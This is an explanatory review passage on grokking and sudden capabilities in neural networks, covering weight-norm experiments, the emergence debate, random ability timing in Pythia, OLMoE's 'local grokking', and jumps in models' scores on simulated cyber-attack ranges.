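Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) reported in *When Data Falls Short* that networks grokked with no weight decay and a steadily rising norm, and argued that this refutes accounts based on falling norms. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion, because the networks with rising norms were learning from a teacher, a transformer that had already grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113. Each student learned the same operation modulo 107 and was trained partly to match the teacher's output probabilities. A network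 trained on 30% of the data with neither a teacher nor weight decay did not grok in 15,000 steps. Students generalized from only 20% of the data, where ordinary training failed even after 30,000 steps, so the teacher evidently supplied much of what they needed. The experiment shows that the norm can rise while a network generalizes, but it is weak evidence of what a network would do without a teacher.

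Together, these results show that grokking does not require the L2 norm to fall. They do not refute the theory of Lyu and colleagues, who never claimed that weight decay was the only cause and had described two ways grokking could happen without it.

### When weight decay finds the wrong answer

Notsawo and colleagues found a more direct challenge, a task where large starting weights and small weight decay fail to produce grokking. The network must recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums of those numbers. With a weak L1 penalty, the training error fell quickly and the recovery error followed much later, as in grokking. With weight decay and large starting weights, the recovery error also dropped abruptly after a delay, but the recovered list was still far from correct. They called this "grokking without understanding", a phrase from earlier work on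 linear models.

The model here is purely linear, and its weights are the 100 numbers themselves. Its features can't change, so it can't enter the rich regime. Thirty measurements leave at least 70 directions in which the weights can move without affecting the training error, and large random starting values add noise in those directions. Weight decay eventually removes the noise, which accounts for the sudden improvement. The weights then settle at the solution with the smallest L2 norm, which is a poor fit for a sparse target, as it was in the three-coordinate task.

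Notsawo and colleagues acknowledged that their setting violates an assumption of the proof by Lyu and colleagues. One mismatch is that the proof starts from weights that give an output of zero for every input, which a linear model can do only if all its weights are zero. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each number as a product of more than two weights, large starting weights and small weight decay did produce grokking.

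So the counterexample shows a limit on the theory's scope more than an error in it. Still, someone looking only at the error curve could mistake it for the beginning of real learning. Misgrokking is a similar reason for caution in a setting that the theory does cover.

### How the norm affects the delay

Boursier and colleagues proved that as the weight decay approaches zero, the weights always move in the direction that reduces the norm fastest without worsening the fit. This motion is called a Riemannian gradient flow. Unlike the theorem by Lyu and colleagues, this result also covers where training ends up.

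In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a network on half the entries of a 20 × 20 table of rank 3. The network fitted those entries almost at once, but with a table of higher rank. From about t = 100, all but three of that table's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns in it, began to decay towards zero. By about t = 10,000, the network had recovered the true table.

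The theorem concerns only training, so a lower norm does not necessarily mean a better test result. It also excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, including the usual form of modular addition, because without weight decay the weights would grow forever. The weights change smoothly along this path, so any sudden jump must come from the way accuracy depends on the weights or from plotting time on a logarithmic scale.

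Boursier and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. This seems too strong, because Prieto and colleagues list several papers, including the one by Kumar and colleagues, that report grokking in shallow networks trained with squared loss and no regularization.

Two papers from largely the same group tried to quantify the role of the norm. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a formula much like Liu and colleagues' formula for the waiting time, but measured from the norm at memorization instead of the starting norm. Across 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay and the learning rate as predicted. At the moment of memorization, the formula predicted the remaining delay with an average error of about 35%. They also claimed that a higher norm at memorization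 is necessary for any delay, but given the results with rising norms, this can hold at most for training with weight decay.

The experiments in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* controlled the norm directly. The researchers first let a network train freely and recorded its norm when it grokked. They then trained identical copies and, from a point after memorization, rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The task was addition modulo 59, with 16 random starts for each setting. They repeated the experiment on a small attention network without layer normalization, a common operation that rescales the signals inside a network.

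| Norm, as a multiple of its natural value | Median steps to grok, two-layer network | Median steps to grok, attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | not tested |

In the two-layer network, each increase of 10 percentage points in the held norm roughly doubled the wait, up to a norm multiple of about 1.25. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm afterward, had little effect because training soon brought the norm back.

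The network could grok at every norm in the table, so it does not have to enter the Goldilocks zone to grok. At 1.30 times the natural norm, no run grokked before 20,000 steps, and the researchers had at first concluded from a shorter experiment that a high norm prevents grokking. Any network that "did not grok" within a fixed number of steps might likewise have grokked later, including those that Singh and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps.

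These results broadly fit the kernel explanation, since a network with a larger norm needs to change its features less. But the theory does not predict an exponential delay, and the researchers did not derive one.

They also found that the waves in the network's representation of the numbers grew sharper while the norm was falling. This connects the norm to the circuit account only through timing. They did not manipulate the circuit, so the result doesn't show that the falling norm caused the circuit to form.

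The weight norm had much less effect on the timing of grokking in an attention network with layer normalization. Holding any one group of weights above its natural norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, because normalization largely cancels the effect of scaling the weights that come before it. Nearly all large language models use this kind of normalization, so their total weight norm is unlikely to reliably predict when a new ability will appear.

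## 2022 to 2026: Sudden capabilities in large language models

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Its overall training loss usually falls smoothly, yet researchers often report that such models have suddenly gained an ability. These reports can refer to any of three events:

- Grokking, when results on new problems improve long after the training loss has settled.
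- Abrupt learning, when the training loss itself drops suddenly, at least on some kinds of example.
- A jump between models, when a larger or newer model can do something that a smaller or older one could not.

Li's two papers cover only grokking. A jump in capability between two finished models might come from grokking or abrupt learning in the newer one, but also from more data, a better training method or the way the test is scored.

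### The emergence debate

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did about as well as guessing while models above a certain size did far better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict how the loss will fall as a model grows but not which abilities it will gain, so they may release a model without knowing what harm it can do.

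Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets the full answer right about 0.1% of the time (0.50¹⁰). At 80% per token, it gets the full answer right 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like no progress for a long time, followed by a surge.

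This explains some reported cases but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures and in the loss on single examples. The objection is also about whether the jumps can be predicted, not whether they matter, since accuracy really does rise from 11% to 60% for someone who needs the full answer.

### Abilities that arrive at random times

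In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden changes within single training runs. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each size from different random starting weights.

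In one simple task, the model saw a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. Others involved continuing a numbered list or choosing the right name to finish a sentence about two people. All ten runs at each of the two largest model sizes learned to copy the string, but some runs of smaller models never did. The successful runs learned this at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

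Chance can therefore make a gradual trend look like a threshold. Rosie Zhao and colleagues had already found that separately trained models of the same size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it completely, and that the share that succeed grows with size. Suppose 30% of small models and 70% of large models succeed. Someone who trains one of each has a 49% chance of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed, and could easily conclude that the ability requires a minimum model size. Few developers can afford to train their largest model ten times to check whether the result was due to chance.

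To get around the scoring objection, Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to the right token. It stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This is good evidence of a fast change, though probability can also make a change look sharper than it is. If the log odds of the right token rise steadily from −6 to 3, its probability rises only from 0.2% to 5% in the first third of the climb, then reaches 95% by the end.

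The leap was also measured on a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the same task, the ability appeared at different times on different prompts, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly. This may partly explain why van der Wal and colleagues found broadly consistent timing across runs, with some exceptions.

A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens feed into each prediction. When the copying ability appeared, some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on a few relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this shift caused the new ability by inserting the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the change into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else needed for copying.

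They also trained small transformers on an artificial puzzle in which each output bit depended on 8 of 16 input bits. Training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased the attention towards the correct bits, training converged in under 1,000 steps.

Baherwani and colleagues distinguish this plateau from grokking. The loss stays high during the plateau because training has not yet found the right attention pattern, whereas in Li's theory the loss is already low and training moves from one solution that fits the data to another. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that they tested only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights.

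### Did OLMoE grok?

The closest evidence of grokking in a language model of practical size comes from *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* by Ziyue Li (not Zhiyuan Li), Fan and Zhou (2025). They studied OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, during pretraining, the long first stage of training, which uses general text. OLMoE is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

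They examined ten checkpoints at intervals of roughly 120,000 steps. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They chose the threshold so that 20 to 25% of passages qualified before the end of training. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then gave it benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

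In each subject, accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many passages, and mathematics and code required the most. Ziyue Li and colleagues then grouped the passages by when the model memorized them and the questions by when it began to answer them consistently. They paired the groups whose texts were most alike. In all four mathematics pairs they plotted, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the passages had levelled off. They called this "local grokking" because the timing of the jump varied between pairs.

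These jumps look sharp largely because of how the questions are grouped. Each question is grouped by the first checkpoint from which the model answers it correctly, with at most one later error. Each group's accuracy is therefore bound to be high from that checkpoint on and lower just before it. A model that only guessed the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions at every checkpoint would produce the same pattern. By luck, it would get about 310 of them wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at the last four, and a plot of those questions alone would show accuracy rising from 0 to 100%.

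OLMoE's overall accuracy rose, so it did learn, but the plots don't show that it learned any group of questions suddenly. The checkpoints are also too far apart to establish this, because a gain spread over 100,000 steps could look the same as one that took 100.

The delay is more believable than the sharpness, although selection affects it too. Ziyue Li and colleagues concentrated on passages that the model memorized early, because more checkpoints followed them. If the model becomes able to answer different questions at times spread throughout training, most of those times will fall after any early date. Pairing the passages with unrelated questions would help check this. If the delay were just as long, it would be little evidence of a link between memorizing the passages and answering the questions.

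"Memorized" is also a doubtful description, because OLMoE trained on most of its text about once, and its loss on a passage could settle before it had trained on that passage. Ziyue Li and colleagues acknowledge that this early settling happens because the model combines what it learned from other text, which earlier work might have called generalization.

A rough calculation supports the doubt. Part of the study was repeated on nanoMoE, a model with 55 million weights trained on about 25 billion tokens. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) estimated that their small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, nanoMoE could store 43 million bits, or less than 0.002 bits for each token it saw. Even if this estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the model must have predicted most of its training text from general patterns.

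The measurements inside OLMoE are more informative. Ziyue Li and colleagues recorded which experts the model used at each layer for each passage. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the routes for different passages in the same subject became more alike, so the model was still reorganizing itself while that loss was flat. Routes for mathematics and code did not converge on each other in the same way, which is evidence against a general drift in the routing.

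Their two routing measures also correlated with benchmark accuracy, at 0.92 or more in absolute value, while the correlations for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. But these correlations used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, apparently about five per subject. Over so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with accuracy. The result does not show that the routing could have predicted when the rise would begin.

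Ziyue Li and colleagues also proved a bound on the model's error, but they assumed the kernel regime and fixed routing. The bound can therefore be used to compare fixed routing patterns, but not to explain why routing changes during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that a theorem about the kernel regime may explain why training converges without explaining how features develop.

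### How far pretraining is from the theorem

Pretraining violates nearly every condition of the theorem by Lyu and colleagues:

| The theorem | Typical language-model pretraining |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous network | Normalization layers and connections that skip layers |
| Very large starting weights | Modest starting weights, chosen for stability |
| Gradient flow | AdamW, with finite steps on random batches |
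| Two classes, with every example fitted | Tens of thousands of possible tokens, and a loss that never reaches zero |
| The same examples throughout | Nearly one pass through the data |

Some of these differences matter more than others. AdamW has its own implicit bias, so using it instead of gradient flow changes which solutions training favors but doesn't remove the preference. Weight decay also has enough time to take effect. With a learning rate (η) of 0.0003 and a weight decay (λ) of 0.1, both common choices, its timescale of 1/(ηλ) is about 33,000 steps, much shorter than a Pythia run.

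Normalization is a bigger problem because it largely cancels the scale of the weights just before it, so the power L is effectively zero for those weights. The amplification that runs out at the end of the kernel regime in the proof is then missing from the start. Networks with normalization can still grok, as Song and Ye's transformers did, but this proof doesn't explain why.

The lack of repetition may matter most. In a single pass over the data, the next batch is nearly always new, so memorizing the last one helps only to the extent that it teaches the model something general. The training loss therefore has little opportunity to settle while performance on similar new text remains poor.

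Song and Ye found something similar in small transformers learning modular division. The transformers grokked consistently only when they were large enough to memorize the training examples at least about as fast as they could learn to divide. Smaller ones often generalized with no delay, even when they were large enough to memorize the whole training set. Using results for moduli up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that no transformer of any size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168, because memorizing the training set would take too long. For moduli 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in every one of its ten runs.

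Division tables are very different from ordinary text, but this result suggests that grokking should be less common when data is plentiful. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset is much closer to the theorem's setting, as is training on text that recurs often in the pretraining data.

The broader idea of implicit bias has better support in language models, including from Li's own work. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), Hong Liu, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained models on simplified datasets for which they knew the lowest achievable loss. Models that reached this loss still differed in their performance on later tasks. Performance improved with longer training after convergence, a larger model or a different training algorithm. The models that did better lay in flatter regions of the loss landscape. Liu and colleagues proved that the noise from training on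 small batches steers models toward such regions, much as label noise does in Li's 2021 analysis.

This is evidence that a language model can keep improving in ways its pretraining loss doesn't reflect, but not that it improves suddenly. The simplified datasets also let the models reach a minimum of the loss that real pretraining does not.

### Can tests during training give enough warning?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that if a little more training or a slightly larger model can suddenly produce a new ability, then testing intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance about the safety of the final model. Trends fitted to smaller models give similarly limited assurance about larger ones.

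The random timing in Pythia strengthens this argument, because even an earlier run of the same size may be a poor guide to when an ability will appear. The argument is weaker for release decisions, since developers can test the finished model. It matters more for earlier decisions, such as how tightly to guard the weights during training or whether to begin a larger run. More frequent tests would also help with abrupt learning, though they can detect an ability only after it appears.

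Measurements inside a model might give earlier warning of a sudden jump. The review describes work by Chen and colleagues on a language model that fills in missing words. The model developed attention patterns that follow sentence grammar before it improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause.

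Nearly all such evidence is retrospective, however, as were the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues. The Pythia experiment was also retrospective, because Baherwani and colleagues needed the later checkpoint to know which attention patterns to insert into the earlier one. The review also warns that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

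Another approach does not require knowing the mechanism. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the task of interest, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data and used the trend to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This is closer to a real forecast, but a developer must already know which ability to look for, and a new generation of models may use far more than four times the computation.

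### A jump in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours.

Mythos completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Every earlier model had failed, so the completion rate rose from 0 to 30%. The average number of steps completed rose less dramatically, from 16 (50%) for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 22 (69%) for Mythos, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

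AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much larger jump. Both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

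The arithmetic of ten-token answers also applies to an attack with 30 steps that must all succeed. A model that completes each step 90% of the time will finish the attack 4% of the time, and one that completes each step 99.5% of the time will finish it 86% of the time. In real attacks, a model can retry a step or find another route, so one failure need not end the attack. Still, all-or-nothing scoring can make a moderate difference in reliability look close to the difference between never and always succeeding. Whether the difference is moderate depends on the measure, since the second model fails at each step one-twentieth as often.

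The score on Zero Energy probably exaggerates how abruptly hacking skill improved, because a broader test shows a large but partial gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, includes a set of 226 hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), the largest improvement on any of Irregular's three sets of tests. The Zero Energy score still reflects the practical difference for the owner of such a network, who cares mainly whether the whole attack succeeds.

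The test conditions also favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The results are therefore weaker evidence of what the public version could do to a defended company. Scores from finished models also cannot show whether the skill arrived suddenly during training, let alone whether either Astra model grokked.
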